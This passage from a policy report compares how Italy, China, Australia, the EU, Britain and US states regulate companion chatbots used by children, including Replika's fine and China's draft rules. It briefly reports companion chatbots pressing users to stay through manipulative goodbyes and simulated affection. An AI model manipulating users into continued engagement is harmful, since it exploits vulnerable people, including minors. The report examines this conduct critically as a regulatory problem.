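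The authority had cited risks to children, but its legal case concerned data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to process personal information, and Luka had not properly identified one for Replika. The company's privacy policy also broke the rules on telling users what happens to their data, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*.

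Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to bring its data processing into line with the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates the decision to 10 April 2025, more than two years after the suspension. Luka had added an age check by then, but the Garante's technical tests still found several deficiencies in it. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI*, adds that the Garante reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka had a legal basis for using data throughout the model's life, including training.

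The suspension worked faster than a fine could have. It gave Luka an immediate reason to add an age check and protected Italian children while the authority investigated. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after a similar order from the same authority, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and a question about users' age.

The Italian decision on Replika did not treat the companion's simulated affection for users as a breach. Luka could have corrected every breach and still run a companion that pressed users to stay, as Replika sometimes did in De Freitas's study. Data-protection law can limit the private information such a companion stores, but it is poorly suited to deciding what the companion should say.

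### China's draft rules on humanlike AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Operators would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to provide a minors' mode with time limits and reminders, and let guardians see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

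If any user clearly talked about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This goes further than California's rule, which an operator can meet by giving the child a direct connection to a helpline. But a rule that always involves a guardian could endanger a child whose guardian is abusive.

The draft would also bar operators from obstructing a user who wants to leave, which would address the manipulative goodbyes. Operators would have to carry out a safety assessment once they reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Those thresholds track the number of people at risk better than California's audit exemption, which depends on revenue.

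The same draft requires chatbots to follow the state's political rules on content. A democratic legislature could adopt the staffed crisis response or the user thresholds without those rules, but it would have to give chatbot companies and users a way to challenge the regulator's decisions.

### What each approach can reach

The next table applies the rules to four problems with a 14-year-old's companion chatbot. It assumes that all the Australian and American rules discussed are in force and that the chatbot is a stand-alone product covered by both states' laws.

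| Problem | Australia | European Union | Britain | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It says "I missed you" | A breach only if it also fosters dependence in place of people | A breach only if significant harm is likely | No specific rule | Both prohibit it |
| It ignores a message about suicide | The codes require crisis information; the duty of care should cover the risk | No specific crisis protocol | Depends on whether the Online Safety Act covers it | Both require a crisis protocol |
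| It trains on her chats by default | Mainly a matter for privacy law | Needs a legal basis under the GDPR | Needs a compelling reason under the Children's Code | No express rule on the default |
| It accepts a false birth date | The codes require suitable age assurance for restricted material | Regulators can treat weak checks as a data breach of duty | Depends on the risk to her data and the content available | California may accept a device signal; New York requires a better method for restricted features |

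The American laws are strongest against harms caused by particular statements. California's list includes claims of love, so an operator can remove them from its chatbot before anyone proves that a child became dependent. California also requires audits and lets injured children sue over violations of many of the listed protections. The EU's AI Act has no comparable list for companion chatbots, though people who suffer damage from a breach of the GDPR can seek compensation in court.

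European data-protection law regulates more of how a company handles personal information. It protects adults as well as minors, so a 14-year-old who passes as an adult is still covered by many of its protections. A European regulator can also suspend data processing without first going to court, as Italy's did. New York's attorney general can act before a violation happens, but has to ask a judge for an order.

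Australia's transparency notices fill a gap in both American laws. The regulator made companies answer detailed questions and published what it learned, whereas California lets operators keep their risk assessments private. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists provisions in the Australian bill on data access for research and on "sock puppet identities". These invented accounts would let testers see what a chatbot tells a child instead of relying on the company's description.

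Regulators have less power over companies based abroad. When Chub AI left Australia, children there lost easy access to it, but a teenager using a VPN might still get in, and the product stayed available elsewhere. A small company with no office or assets in Australia could also ignore a fine. OpenAI, Character.AI and Luka are all headquartered in California, where state courts could order them to change the products themselves.
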